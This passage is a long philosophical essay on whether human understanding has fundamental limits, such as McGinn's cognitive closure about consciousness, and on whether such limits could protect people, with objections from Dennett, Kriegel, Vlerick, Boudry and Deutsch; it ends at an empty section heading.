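# Whether human understanding has fundamental limits, and whether such limits could protect us

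## The question and the terms it needs

A dog can see seven biscuits, but no amount of looking or training will teach it that seven is a prime number, a whole number above 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself. Philosophers have long asked whether there are likewise truths that another kind of mind could grasp but no human ever will. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, describe a group of thinkers, the "new mysterians", who believe there are. They argue that the human brain, also a product of evolution, must have blind spots, just as dogs and pigs will never understand prime numbers or the rules of chess. The best known of them is Colin McGinn, who holds that the make-up of the human mind prevents people from understanding the link between consciousness and the brain.

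A further question is whether such limits benefit people. Dogs do not understand enough to build weapons or to worry about the death of the sun. If some truths are beyond human understanding, understanding some of them might have hurt people.

Doubts about the reach of the mind are much older than the theory of evolution. At the end of the seventeenth century, John Locke devoted a chapter of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* to the extent of human knowledge. According to *John Locke*, an overview of his philosophy, he thought people were unlikely ever to arrive at a true science of the physical world, because its objects are too small or too large for them. George Berkeley, in *Principles* (1710), suspected that philosophers were blaming their faculties for difficulties that came from their own false principles. Later in the century, Immanuel Kant argued that the mind orders all experience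 through a fixed set of categories, such as cause, and that we cannot know things as they are in themselves. In 1872 the German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond gave the claim its motto in *Ignoramos et ignorabimus*, an address to a congress of scientists and physicians. He said that a scientist facing an ordinary open problem admits *ignoramus*, "we do not know", and may hope to know one day. He saw no such hope of understanding the nature of matter and force or the origin of consciousness, so there he said *ignorabimus*, "we will not know". The mathematician David Hilbert replied in 1900 that there is no ignorabimus in mathematics.

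### Knowing, comprehending, using and checking

Much of the dispute depends on the meaning of "understand", which covers several achievements that a person can have separately. Someone who sees the sky darken at noon may know that an eclipse is occurring without knowing why. *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, by Stephen Grimm, describes a prominent view, with roots in Aristotle, that we move from knowing that something happened to understanding why it happened by learning its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) adds that understanding involves grasping connections, whereas a person can know that it is raining from one glance out of the window and know very little else about rain. Understanding why coffee spilled, for example, means tracing the spill to the knee that jostled the table. On some accounts in the entry, understanding also involves grasping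 possibilities, so someone who understands the spill can say what would have happened had the knee stayed still. Below, "comprehension" means this grasp of why something is so.

Feeling that you understand something is a poor guide to whether you do. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Conspiracy theories, for example, often make people feel that they understand events they have misunderstood.

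People can also use what they do not comprehend. Satellite navigation depends on the physics of curved space-time, but drivers can follow its directions without knowing any physics. People can also verify a result, which means establishing that it is correct, without comprehending it. A clerk who has never heard of prime numbers can confirm on a calculator that 83 times 97 is 8,051, and so show a mathematician that 8,051 is not prime. Something may therefore "exceed human understanding" in the sense that people cannot comprehend it, even though they can still use it and check it.

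### Kinds of limit

Some limits come from missing evidence. Nobody can observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe, and Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that an extraterrestrial would face the same obstacle, whatever its faculties. They add that if some natural processes are truly indeterministic, even a godlike mind could not predict their outcomes with certainty. We can't infer anything about a mind from its failure in either case, and a person who somehow received a photograph from beyond that edge might understand it fully.

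The dog's limit is conceptual, a kind of limit McGinn calls cognitive closure. He defined it in 1989 for types of mind rather than individuals: a type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot be extended to grasp it. A capacity limit instead bounds how much a mind can hold or process at once, whatever concepts it has. For example, no scientist could work through a model of the planet's climate in their head, although each step is ordinary arithmetic. Logic also sets limits. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether that program will ever stop, and neither more memory nor a new concept would change this.

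Limits also differ in whom they apply to. Some apply to individuals but not to humanity as a whole. Detecting the particle known as the Higgs boson took thousands of people, and probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery, but Boudry and colleagues argue that the scientific community understands it collectively. McGinn's proposed limit would apply to every human being but might not apply to a mind built differently. A universal limit would apply to every finite mind, however capable, and Turing's result is the standard candidate.

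Du Bois-Reymond's limit on explaining consciousness was universal in this sense, and he argued for it by imagining a more capable mind. He borrowed the idea from the French astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace, who had described an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every atom at one instant, and can calculate the whole past and future from them. Such an intellect could follow each atom of a brain while its owner did a sum or suffered a toothache, but it would find only matter in motion. Motion, he reasoned, can only produce more motion or turn into potential energy, and the total energy stays the same, so the physical cause is used up entirely in its physical effect and nothing is left to account for a sensation. He then supposed that such an intellect reassembled Julius Caesar, atom by atom, as he stood at the Rubicon. The copy would have Caesar's memories and ambitions,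 but its maker would have no idea how the atoms had come to think.

The argument depends on a nineteenth-century standard of explanation, on which the fullest knowledge of any system is knowledge of the mechanics of its particles. Someone who rejects that standard can accept every step about energy and still deny the conclusion. Du Bois-Reymond allowed that his two limits might be one, so that whoever understood matter and force would also see how these could feel, though he thought it pointless to pursue the question. It matters in practice whether the limit binds every mind or only human ones. If it binds every mind, as he believed, nobody has the answer. If it binds only humans, another mind might have the answer, and people would then have to decide what to do with an answer they could not follow.

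Only some of these limits are fundamental limits on human understanding. As Vlerick (2014) stresses, advocates of closure claim that certain things must remain unknown to beings like us, not just that some things are unknown or will remain so. The linguist Noam Chomsky calls a question a "problem" if people could solve it in principle and a "mystery" if they could not. Lack of time, money or interest and gaps in one person's education therefore do not count as fundamental limits. Missing evidence does not count either, even if it stays missing for ever, because its source is the observer's place in the universe.

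Capacity limits are harder to classify because the answer depends on what one counts as part of a human mind. Boudry and colleagues draw a comparison with eyesight. Bare eyes cannot detect X-rays, but photographic film can record them as an image that eyes can see. Writing, mathematics, computers and other people similarly serve as scaffolding, which lets people think what an unaided brain could not. A limit of capacity or concepts is fundamental only if it remains even with scaffolding.

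The same authors distinguish hard limits, which block further progress, from soft limits, which make each step harder than the last but never impossible. They quote the physicist Max Planck, who observed that each advance in science makes the next task more difficult. A soft limit is not closure in McGinn's sense, since it doesn't rule out further progress. It could still halt inquiry once the next step takes more effort than anyone is willing to make, and while the effort required stays that high, it may keep people away from a danger about as well as a hard limit would.

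### Representational and psychological closure

Mathematicians know a great deal about the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of the cube. It has 16 corners and 32 edges, and they can derive its symmetries and the shadows it would cast in three dimensions. Whether any of them can see one in the mind's eye is doubtful. Cases like this led Vlerick and Boudry to separate two conditions that the word "closure" had run together. Representational closure is the inability, in principle, to produce a true theory of something. Psychological closure is the inability, in principle, to make intuitive sense of a theory, even a true one that is already on paper. (In their later article with the physicist Taner Edis they renamed it "imaginative closure", because "psychological" seemed too broad.)

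Representational closure concerns the fit between theories and the world, and psychological closure the fit between a theory and a mind. A theory can fit one well without fitting the other. Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the earth at the centre, is easy to follow but false. Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms, seems to be the reverse, since physicists can write it down and use it but struggle to picture what it describes.

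A small calculation shows where the difficulty lies. Quantum mechanics gives each possible outcome an amplitude, which is a complex number, and the squared magnitude of the amplitude is the probability of the outcome. Suppose that a particle can reach a point on a screen by two routes, with amplitudes a and b, and that nothing records which route it took. The amplitudes add before the squaring:

P = |a + b|²

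If a is 1/2 and b is −1/2, the probability of arrival with only one route open is (1/2)² or (−1/2)², both of which equal 1/4. With both routes open, it is (1/2 − 1/2)², or 0, so the particle never arrives at that point. The arithmetic is simple, but the result is unlike anything in ordinary experience, where opening a second door to a house does not keep visitors out.

Quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, yet Richard Feynman, who won a Nobel Prize for work on it, said that "nobody understands quantum mechanics". Physicists do not even try to agree on a true picture of a quantum state. Boudry and colleagues explain that physicists can replace amplitudes with Wigner functions, which resemble ordinary probabilities except that they can be negative, and get the same predictions.

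It is less clear whether this amounts to psychological closure. Vlerick and Boudry call superposition, the idea that a particle can be in two places at once, a good candidate. The later article describes something milder, in which beginners can only trust the mathematics, but experts often sense that a conclusion is wrong before they can say why and can estimate a result before calculating it in detail. That looks like slow progress, and difficulty does not establish that understanding is impossible in principle. A physicist can also explain that the particle in the example never arrives because the amplitudes cancel, and can say what would change if someone closed one route. By the standard of grasping connections, the physicist understands a fair amount without being able to picture it.

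People who have a true theory can build things with it, whether or not they find it intuitive. Psychological closure by itself therefore cannot protect us from harms that people can cause using only the equations.

### What it means for a limit to protect

Many medicine bottles have a cap that opens only if you push down while turning it. A toddler who cannot work this out does not get at the pills. The toddler's failure to understand the cap is a protective limit, meaning it prevents a harm that understanding would have made possible.

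Saying that a limit prevents harm is different from saying that it exists because it prevents harm. Manufacturers made the cap to prevent harm, but it relies on a weakness in the toddler's mind that was there anyway. To show that evolution limited human understanding to keep us safe, one would need evidence that ancestors who understood more were harmed as a result and left fewer descendants. The psychologist Steven Pinker's explanation of why brains have limits, which Boudry and colleagues summarise, doesn't depend on such evidence. He argues that our ancestors could spread their genes without understanding the universe at large, so equipping them to understand it would have wasted resources. On this account, any protection the limits give us is a by-product of avoiding that waste.

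A safeguard must also remain dependable when circumstances change. The toddler will soon be five, and may already have an older sister who can do what the toddler can't. How a limit arose is little guide to whether it will hold, because an accidental limit can last and one that evolved for protection can fail in an environment unlike the one it evolved in.

It is easy to claim that a limit on human understanding protects us, because anyone can point to a harm that has not happened and to something people do not understand. Five steps test whether the two are connected.

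1. Name the harm, and say who would suffer it. For the bottle it is the poisoning of a small child.
2. Show that the harm passes through comprehension. If toddlers fail with the cap only because their hands are weak, then what they understand about it is beside the point.
3. Show that the limit blocks that path. A child who has seen the trick and finds it too much trouble is not under a limit.
4. Look for a route around the limit. The sister can open the bottle, or someone can leave the cap off. Where the danger lies in knowledge, the usual routes are scaffolding, imitation and help from a more capable mind, all of which can give a person the use of something without comprehension of it.
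5. Count the cost. Adults with arthritis cannot open the bottle either, and some of them need the pills. A limit on understanding has costs of the same sort, since a theory that would explain how to make a poison may also explain how to treat it.

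## The argument that our mental make-up closes off some truths

The most detailed argument for a conceptual limit on human understanding concerns consciousness. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn argued that no human being will ever learn how the brain produces consciousness, even though the explanation involves nothing supernatural. Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued more generally that some truths must be beyond human understanding, without saying which. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that reality could contain such truths, in response to those who think the idea makes no sense.

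### McGinn's argument about consciousness

To illustrate closure, McGinn invented a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. He called it a Humean mind, after David Hume, who thought human minds work this way. Such a mind could notice that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises with its temperature, and wonder why. The explanation involves molecules, which are too small to perceive, so gases would always baffle this mind, though there is nothing mysterious about them. McGinn thinks people are in the same position with consciousness.

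His argument has five steps.

1. Some natural property of the brain explains consciousness. McGinn calls it P. Brain states cause conscious states, and he rejects the view that this is a brute fact with no explanation, as well as the view that it is a miracle. He compares the origin of life, which must have some natural explanation whether or not anyone can find it.
2. Introspection cannot reveal P. Someone with toothache is directly aware of the pain but not of how it depends on nerve cells. Closer attention only gives more detail about the pain, and analysing the concept of pain doesn't help either.
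3. Perception cannot reveal P. A surgeon can see the colour and shape of a living brain but not what its owner is feeling. The senses present things as laid out in space, and McGinn cannot conceive of any spatial property that would make the link intelligible. He invites readers to try.
4. Inference from what people perceive in the brain cannot reach P. Scientists do arrive at things they cannot perceive, such as molecules, by imagining smaller versions of things they can. Smaller versions of what they see in the brain would be no more help than the originals. Freer kinds of inference fail too, because scientists have reason to postulate only what their data require. Physical events in the brain have physical explanations, so data about them never require consciousness, or a property that explains it.
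5. Introspection and the study of the brain are the only two routes to P. Human beings are therefore cognitively closed to it.

If the argument is sound, there is one particular problem that no human being can solve, however intelligent. McGinn says that even descendants with much larger frontal lobes would fail if they still formed their concepts of the world through perception and introspection. He leaves open whether a very different kind of mind could succeed, but says he would not be surprised if the limit applied to every mind.

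The last step is the weakest, because McGinn considers the two routes one at a time, while scientists who study consciousness use both. They ask volunteers what they are experiencing and match the answers to brain activity. Consciousness is then part of the data, so the reasoning in the fourth step no longer applies as it stands. McGinn concludes there only that studies of the brain "alone" will not find P. He also asserts that no concept from either side could bridge the gap, but that is very close to what he set out to prove. He cannot object that the two sides come from different faculties, because he argues elsewhere in the paper that people can understand a link between things known through different faculties.

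Mathematics may also offer a third route. McGinn allows that mathematical concepts seem to come from neither perception nor introspection, and he imagines a mind, perhaps God's, that understands the brain and consciousness entirely in mathematical terms. But people can form mathematical concepts too. The amplitudes of quantum mechanics, for example, are complex numbers, which nobody arrived at by imagining smaller versions of visible objects. McGinn does not try to show that no mathematical concept available to people could capture P, though his argument depends on it.

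Işıkgil (2017), in *An Analysis on McGinn's Mysterianism*, reports that the philosopher Erhan Demircioglu argues McGinn's reasons for closure contradict his claim that a natural solution exists. The worry is understandable, because if no spatial property could explain consciousness, it is unclear what makes P a natural property of the brain, an object in space. Işıkgil herself finds no contradiction, and McGinn could reply that physics has already moved beyond the everyday idea of a natural property. But that reply would weaken his third step, because it would mean people have discovered properties far from anything they perceive.

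McGinn has a separate argument about bats, which navigate by the echoes of their own calls. As *On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences* sets it out, fully understanding a theory requires grasping every concept in it. A theory of how a bat's brain produces its experience of echoes would include a concept of that experience. People can grasp such a concept only by having the experience, which they cannot do, so they cannot fully understand the theory. The philosopher Robert Kirk objected that it is unfair to demand that a theory give its readers an experience, since no theory could. The paper replies that McGinn makes no such demand, because a theory can successfully explain the bat's experience even if people cannot fully understand it.

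That reply seems right, but the argument establishes less than the one about P. People have concepts of their own experiences, so the argument leaves the human case open. It also concerns only full understanding. A zoologist with the theory might know exactly which change in a bat's brain would alter its experience, and could explain a good deal with the theory, without knowing what the experience is like.

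### The conjecture about parts and laws

McGinn offered a more general diagnosis in *Problems in Philosophy* (1993). He conjectured that people understand something by identifying its basic parts and the laws by which they combine, which he called "Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings", or CALM. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, reduces the argument to two premises: people can grasp only theories of this form, and some aspects of the world do not fit it. If both are true, people cannot grasp those aspects.

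Several successful sciences have this form. Physicists explain objects by their particles, linguists explain sentences by words and grammar, and geometers build figures from lines and planes. Consciousness seems different. *Mysterianism on the Frontiers of the Philosophy of Mind and Cognitive Science* (Pavlov, 2024) relates McGinn's example of someone imagining a red sphere. One can divide the experience into experiences of roundness and redness, but it does not seem to divide into nerve cells. McGinn thought that free will, the self and meaning resist explanation for the same reason. If he is right, a single feature of human thought would explain why so many philosophical problems have lasted so long.

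Vlerick objects that economics, climate science and epidemiology depend on statistics and do not appear to fit the pattern. Climate science is a poor example, because a climate model divides the atmosphere into cells and applies physical laws to each. Epidemiology is a better one, because researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer largely by comparing smokers with other people, before anyone could trace the process in the body part by part. McGinn could answer that the researchers knew the cause without understanding much about how it worked. Even then, his first premise would be a generalisation from a few successful sciences, and he himself presented it as only a "stab" at a theory of how the mind works.

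### Chomsky, Fodor and Nagel

Rats are good at mazes, but a rat will never learn one in which it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky uses this example to illustrate a mystery, as opposed to a problem. The rat is physically able and motivated to get through, and the rule is simple, but the rule depends on a concept that rats cannot form. Chomsky expects people to have similar limits because he thinks that science depends on an inborn "science-forming faculty" and that any biological system has both scope and limits.

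Chomsky bases this argument on his theory of language. Children master a grammar from very little evidence, and he explains this by inborn principles that limit which grammars they consider. Those principles would also prevent a child from picking up a language that broke them. Similarly, an inborn faculty for science would lead people quickly to some theories and keep them from others, and alien scientists with a different faculty might find the theories that people miss. Chomsky thinks any mental ability comes with such limits, because a mind needs built-in structure to learn anything, and that structure also restricts what it can learn.

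Fodor called the same condition "epistemic boundedness". He reasoned that any psychology must attribute some inborn structure to the mind, because things without it, such as bricks, do not learn or have beliefs. He wrote that it is hard to see how such a structure could fail to restrict the beliefs a mind can hold. He also believed that every basic concept is innate, even that of a proton, and that people can only recombine the ones they have. If so, people may lack concepts that a true science needs. If Chomsky and Fodor are right, people should expect some truths to be out of reach, but neither says which.

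In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel answered philosophers who think it makes no sense to speak of a reality that people could never conceive. He imagined a population whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They can talk and reason, but none of them could ever understand the theory of relativity. If one of them wondered whether the world contains things that none of them could grasp, adults like us living alongside them could see that the answer is yes. The answer would still be yes if we did not exist, because relativity would still be true and still be beyond them, though nobody could say what they were missing. We might be in the same position. The story shows that the idea of closure makes sense, which is enough to answer Nagel's opponents. It is not evidence that people are closed to anything, because Nagel stipulated that the population has a limit.

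### From inborn constraints to closure

Vlerick accepts that biology constrains human thought but denies that this must put some truths beyond our reach. He distinguishes a representation from the thing it represents. One creature might locate a point on a map by two coordinates, while another divides the map into squares, each square into smaller squares, and so on. The second may be unable to think in coordinates, yet it can locate every point as precisely as the first. Similarly, alien scientists might have theories that no human could follow, while humans have different theories of the same things.

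This shows that constraints do not always result in closure, although some would. A creature that can record only how far left or right a point lies can never record its height, however finely it divides the scale. Whether human thought is closed depends on whether its ways of representing the world are like the grid or like the single scale, and nobody knows how to establish that for human thought as a whole. Vlerick's second objection is that Chomsky, Fodor and McGinn judge the mind without the tools that support it, so the innate limits they describe may not be the limits of people who have those tools. He claims only that biological constraints do not prove closure, not that humans are free of it. This counts only modestly against Fodor, whose main point was that nobody can guarantee that humans are free of closure.

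### Whether McGinn confused two kinds of understanding

Vlerick and Boudry make a different objection to McGinn, arguing that he set out to prove representational closure but that his evidence shows at most psychological closure. They attribute this mistake to the word "understanding", which can refer to either kind of success. They describe four predicaments people might be in regarding some property of the world.

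| Can people produce the true theory? | What can they make intuitive sense of? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The true theory | How DNA carries inherited traits |
| No | Not the true theory, even if someone presented it to them | Consciousness, on their reading of McGinn |
| No | A false theory | The belief that mind and body are separate substances, if McGinn is right |
| Yes | Not the true theory, though they have it | Quantum superposition |

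Vlerick and Boudry say that McGinn overlooks the possibility that people could write down and test a theory they cannot make sense of. He finds that people cannot make sense of how matter produces experience, and concludes that the true theory is out of reach. The symptoms he describes, such as a spinning head, are facts about how thinkers feel. Physicists went on developing theories that offended common sense, and McGinn accepts that people have access to those. Vlerick and Boudry also suspect that the intuitive version of the problem may be faulty, like the question of how an eternal soul enters a body, which has no natural explanation because no such thing happens.

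The charge applies fairly to some of McGinn's argument. His third step depends on readers being unable to conceive of a perceptible property that would dispel the mystery, which is a test of their intuitions. But his fourth step concerns what scientists would have reason to postulate, and a scientist willing to accept a baffling theory might still have no way of arriving at it. Vlerick and Boudry take most of their evidence from the 1993 book and do not answer this step.

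Their table also omits an important case: people might be unable to produce a theory but able to understand it once someone else had produced it. McGinn considers what would happen if God offered people P "on a plate". He thinks their bafflement would end, but adds that this is impossible because people could not form the concept. However, the obstacle he describes is acquiring the concept, and a teacher can sometimes remove that sort of obstacle. For a truth of this kind, the limit would hold only until a more capable mind explained it.

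According to Pavlov, McGinn had not responded to these objections by 2024, so Pavlov offered a defence on his behalf. Physicists can accept curved space-time without picturing it because calculations and experiments support it. For consciousness, there are many conflicting theories, all of which people can state. Pavlov suggests that an intuitive grasp would distinguish the true theory from the rest. That seems too much to ask of intuition, since many false theories have felt obvious. But he has found a gap in the reply to McGinn. If no experiment could separate the rival theories, people would be unable to recognise the true one even if someone had already published it.

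### Asking a question without being able to grasp its answer

McGinn and Chomsky both argue that human understanding probably has limits because that of other animals does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison because people can ask how the brain produces consciousness, whereas monkeys, which cannot understand electrons, are not puzzled by them either, since they cannot pose the question.

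Dennett thought language made the difference. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, the Library of Babel contains every possible book. Dennett reasoned that one of these books must be the best account of consciousness that anyone could write in short, grammatical English sentences. If people can in principle understand every such sentence, he asked, why couldn't they understand the book?

The difficulty is the "if", because a sentence can be short and grammatical and still contain a word for something the reader has no concept of. A definition helps only if the reader can understand its terms. Even the best book in English might be a poor one if English could not express the solution. The library would also hold countless false accounts as fluent as the true one, and a reader could not tell from the sentences which to believe.

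In 2003, Uriah Kriegel made the stronger claim that nobody can formulate a problem without being able to formulate its solution. *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* (Bevandić, 2017) explains the reasoning. Someone who understands the question "What is John's weight?" may not know the answer but knows that "150 pounds" is a possible answer and "yes" is not. In the standard logic of questions, a question is defined by its set of possible answers. Kriegel extends this to problems, arguing that someone who cannot conceive of any possible solution to the problem of consciousness has not fully understood it. Nobody could therefore fully understand the problem and still be closed to its solution.

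Demircioglu defended McGinn against Dennett and Kriegel. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (Demircioglu, 2016) argues that they address only closure that comes from an inability to understand questions, and not closure that has nothing to do with language. An animal that cannot see red, for instance, would not start to see it if it learned to ask what red looks like. Many philosophers believe that people can never know what it is like to be a bat, even though we understand the question. Dennett would not accept this example, since he denied that this is unknowable in principle. *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (Demircioglu, 2017), a reply to Kriegel, rejects both Kriegel's attack on the comparison with animals and his direct argument against McGinn's position.

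Much of this disagreement depends on how well someone has to understand a question. Demircioglu points out that a person can ask about space-time by asking what property physicists call "space-time". Asking this takes almost no grasp of the subject and does not bring the answer within reach. Kriegel claims only that one cannot *fully* understand a problem without conceiving of a solution, and McGinn could agree. He admits that people have trouble stating the problem of consciousness precisely, and he thinks that if they fully knew the natures of brain and consciousness, they would already have solved it. The mind he imagines could be puzzled by a gas without having any idea what sort of thing would explain it.

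Kriegel's argument therefore does not rule out closure, but it does make closure harder to diagnose. When people can only partly state a problem, they may be unable to solve it, or the problem may rest on a confusion, and the two cases could feel exactly the same to them.

### Whether anyone could show that a particular problem is closed

In his later *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn treats closure as ordinary, calling it a biological law that every organism can know some things and not others. His examples include the narrow field of vision, weak memory and the inability to follow very long sentences. A notebook helps with the last two, so they are not fundamental limits in the sense used here. It is easy to accept a law that covers them without believing anything special about consciousness.

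McGinn has also changed his explanation. In 1989 he thought the abilities that make people good at physics might also make them bad at understanding the mind. He now doubts that being good at one thing should make a mind bad at another, and prefers an explanation like Pinker's, that unlimited understanding would have required too many resources. On that explanation, closure is a contingent fact about organisms, and a change in the organism might remove it. Nor can we use the explanation to work out which truths are closed. McGinn concedes that people know many things they don't need for survival, as by-products of useful abilities, and that we have to consider the remaining areas case by case.

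The argument is hard to apply to particular cases. In *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*, McGinn distinguishes being in contact with a thing from having the concepts to describe it. People are in contact with consciousness, so they can at least point to what puzzles them, even if they lack the concepts to describe it. There might also be facts that people can neither encounter nor describe. McGinn considers this idea coherent but says that nobody could give an example, because giving one would require describing it.

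Even for something people can point to, a proof of closure would need a complete account of how people can form concepts. Vlerick argues that this account would have to cover every possible kind of scaffolding, and nobody can predict what tools people will invent. The proof would also need enough information about the solution to show that no way of forming concepts leads to it, but anyone with that much information would already have part of the solution. McGinn tried to avoid this problem by describing P only as whatever explains consciousness and then eliminating the routes to it, so missing a route seriously weakens his argument. Turing could prove that no procedure solves his problem because he had exact definitions of both the procedures and the problem, but there is no such definition of human concept formation.

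Specific claims about what people cannot understand also have a poor record. Locke thought that people could never know what solidity ultimately is, and McGinn grants that Locke now seems to have been wrong about how far people could fathom the physical world. Vlerick cites Kant, who argued that people could conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute. Einstein's theory of relativity later replaced that conception. Both philosophers based their claims on more than people's past failures to understand, but both seem to have mistaken a feature of existing theories for a feature of the mind.

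An outsider would be better placed to identify what a mind cannot learn. People know what prime numbers are, so they can train a dog for years and see exactly what it fails to learn. A more capable mind that had solved the problem of consciousness might be able to test people in the same way. It could perhaps show that it had the answer by using it, for example to predict experiences that no human theory could. But people would find it much harder to confirm that they could never learn the answer themselves.

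The general claim that some truths are closed to people needs no such details and is much more plausible, since it would be surprising if humans were the first animals without conceptual limits. This doesn't prove the claim, because language and tools make people unusual among animals. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that any particular dangerous truth is beyond our reach, so it isn't enough to support the hope that our limits will protect us from that truth.

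## The argument that language and tools remove any ceiling

With pencil and paper, a child can multiply numbers that few adults could multiply in their heads. If people can extend all their mental abilities in this way, we can learn little about what humans will eventually understand by comparing them with dogs and rats. Any protection we get from not understanding something would then last only until someone invented the right tool.

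Boudry and Vlerick base their case for this kind of optimism on the tools people already have, while the physicist David Deutsch starts from the theory of computation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he claims that any mind able to create explanations can, in principle, understand everything that any other mind can.

### How the fourth dimension became usable

Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens notice that evolution has fitted human brains to slow, medium-sized objects, and report that humans will never understand curved space-time. Human biology has changed little since then, but physicists now have a theory of curved space-time.

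The history of four-dimensional geometry, which that theory uses, shows how people got past one such barrier. In 1827 the German mathematician August Möbius considered solids that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. Turning one in ordinary space cannot make it match the other. Möbius saw that a turn through a fourth dimension would make them match, but he dismissed the idea because such a space "cannot be thought".

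Notation offered a way round this. Three coordinates, (x, y, z), fix a point in ordinary space, and the arithmetic works just as well with a fourth, w. Every point of a glove in ordinary space has w = 0. Turning the glove through an angle θ in the plane of x and w moves each point as follows:

(x, y, z, 0) → (x cos θ, y, z, x sin θ)

At 180 degrees the cosine is −1 and the sine is 0, so the point ends up at (−x, y, z, 0). The distances between points never change, so nothing stretches or tears, but the left glove has become a right one. Anyone who knows some trigonometry can check this, even if they can't picture the turn.

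An analogy makes the result easier to grasp. Sliding a paper letter R around on a table will never turn it into its mirror image, but picking it up and flipping it over will. The glove has to be flipped in the same way, through a fourth dimension. Physical models also helped. Around 1900 Alicia Boole Stott, who had little formal training in mathematics, made cardboard models of the slices that four-dimensional solids would leave in ordinary space. Her models matched slices that the Dutch mathematician Pieter Schoute had calculated. In 1908 Hermann Minkowski used four-dimensional geometry to restate Einstein's special theory of relativity, and Einstein later built his theory of gravity on that work. According to Boudry and colleagues, specialists in relativity can develop a more intuitive feel for curved space-time and higher dimensions after years of exposure.

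People can now reason about four-dimensional space, use it in physics and explain why rotating a left-hand glove through it would produce a right-hand one. Möbius may have been right that nobody can picture such a space, but he was wrong to treat that as settling the question.

### Whether endless combination reaches everything

Boudry and colleagues argue that people can combine such devices without end. For example, one metaphor can build on another. Ernest Rutherford compared electrons in an atom to planets orbiting the sun, and Isaac Newton had explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop. They suggest that animal minds may be like adding machines, built for fixed tasks, while human thought is more like a programmable computer. They conclude that anyone who declares a problem permanently mysterious must show that no combination of devices would help, including devices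 that nobody has invented yet.

That is a reasonable demand to make of McGinn, who says that nobody can solve one particular problem. It is less reasonable to make of someone who says only that some truths are probably out of reach. Nobody can survey all future tools, so a pessimist's failure to rule them out is not evidence that one of them will work. In The Conversation in 2019, Boudry called it arrogant to presume that some unknowns will always remain unknown. Presuming that we will eventually know everything would be just as bold, and he and his colleagues accept that inquiry might one day come to an end.

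People could also combine ideas forever without reaching every truth. Hofweber (2017), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, illustrates this with arithmetic. Someone who starts with the whole numbers and can only add, subtract and multiply will never run out of sums to do, but will never reach one half without division or a fraction to start from. Human tools may have a similar gap, and past successes cannot rule it out because they include only the barriers that people overcame. If the alien anthropologists had also listed some truths that humans really will never grasp, nobody today could tell which entries were correct.

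### Understanding held by groups

Division of labour raises a different problem, because a group may understand something that none of its members does. Boudry and colleagues quote Dennett, who thought it a prejudice to suppose that only individuals understand things. But spreading knowledge across many people is not enough for the group to understand it. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn cold and numb, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Together, these published findings gave a reason to try fish oil for Raynaud's, but it would be odd to say that the medical profession understood the connection before anyone had made it.

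The physicists who detected the Higgs boson were in a better position because they shared their results. If someone asked one of them why a measurement was reliable, a colleague could explain. We can reasonably call this collective understanding, and the group could act on it. But each member had to trust the others about much of the work, so they knew that parts of the result were sound without understanding why.

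Humanity might be able to work something out even if no one person could comprehend all of it. Boudry and colleagues make a good case that collaboration extends what humanity can work out, but a weaker one that it extends what any person can comprehend. Many dangers depend on what a group can do. A team that can build a weapon is dangerous even if no member understands the whole design.

### Deutsch's universal explainer

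Deutsch thinks knowledge consists of explanations, which are conjectures about how the world works. According to Physics Today's review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he holds that a good explanation is hard to alter without spoiling it. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a good explanation of the seasons because a different tilt would give different seasons, whereas a story about a grieving goddess is a bad one because a different goddess would do just as well.

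He calls people "universal explainers". The Deep Dish's *Book review* presents this as an all-or-nothing matter: a mind either can create explanations or cannot, and if it can, there is no limit to what it can explain. Together with Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, the review suggests an argument along these lines:

1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
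2. A person can work through a program with pencil and paper, so people are universal in the same sense.
3. A program can reproduce whatever a physical object does, including the thinking of a more capable mind.
4. People could therefore carry out any process of thought that such a mind could, though perhaps much more slowly.
5. People could therefore understand anything that such a mind could explain. It would differ from theirs only in speed and memory.

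In the last step, Deutsch extends universality from computation to explanation. In *David Deutsch's worldview*, Gervet separates a "hardware" claim, that human brains are universal, from a "software" claim, that human explanations are. He considers the hardware claim fairly uncontroversial and thinks Deutsch makes a strong case for the software claim. But steps 1 to 4 support only the hardware claim. Computer scientists can prove that one machine can imitate another because they have exact definitions of machines and programs, but there is no comparable definition of explanation that would let anyone prove that a person who can understand some explanations can understand them all.

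Deutsch also argues that a limit on explanation would be supernatural, because it would make part of the world inexplicable. But something can have an explanation that a particular creature cannot understand. Dogs cannot understand prime numbers, and the structure of their brains presumably explains why. There could likewise be a natural explanation of why people cannot understand something. Deutsch would answer that dogs cannot create explanations at all, whereas people have crossed the one threshold that matters, but he needs to show that there is only one.

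DYEL's *Universal explainers* makes the more modest claim that any human mind can in principle understand whatever any other can. That could be true even if all human minds had the same ceiling. Nagel's imaginary people who never develop beyond the age of nine might all understand one another's explanations, but none of them could understand relativity.

### Carrying out a program and understanding it

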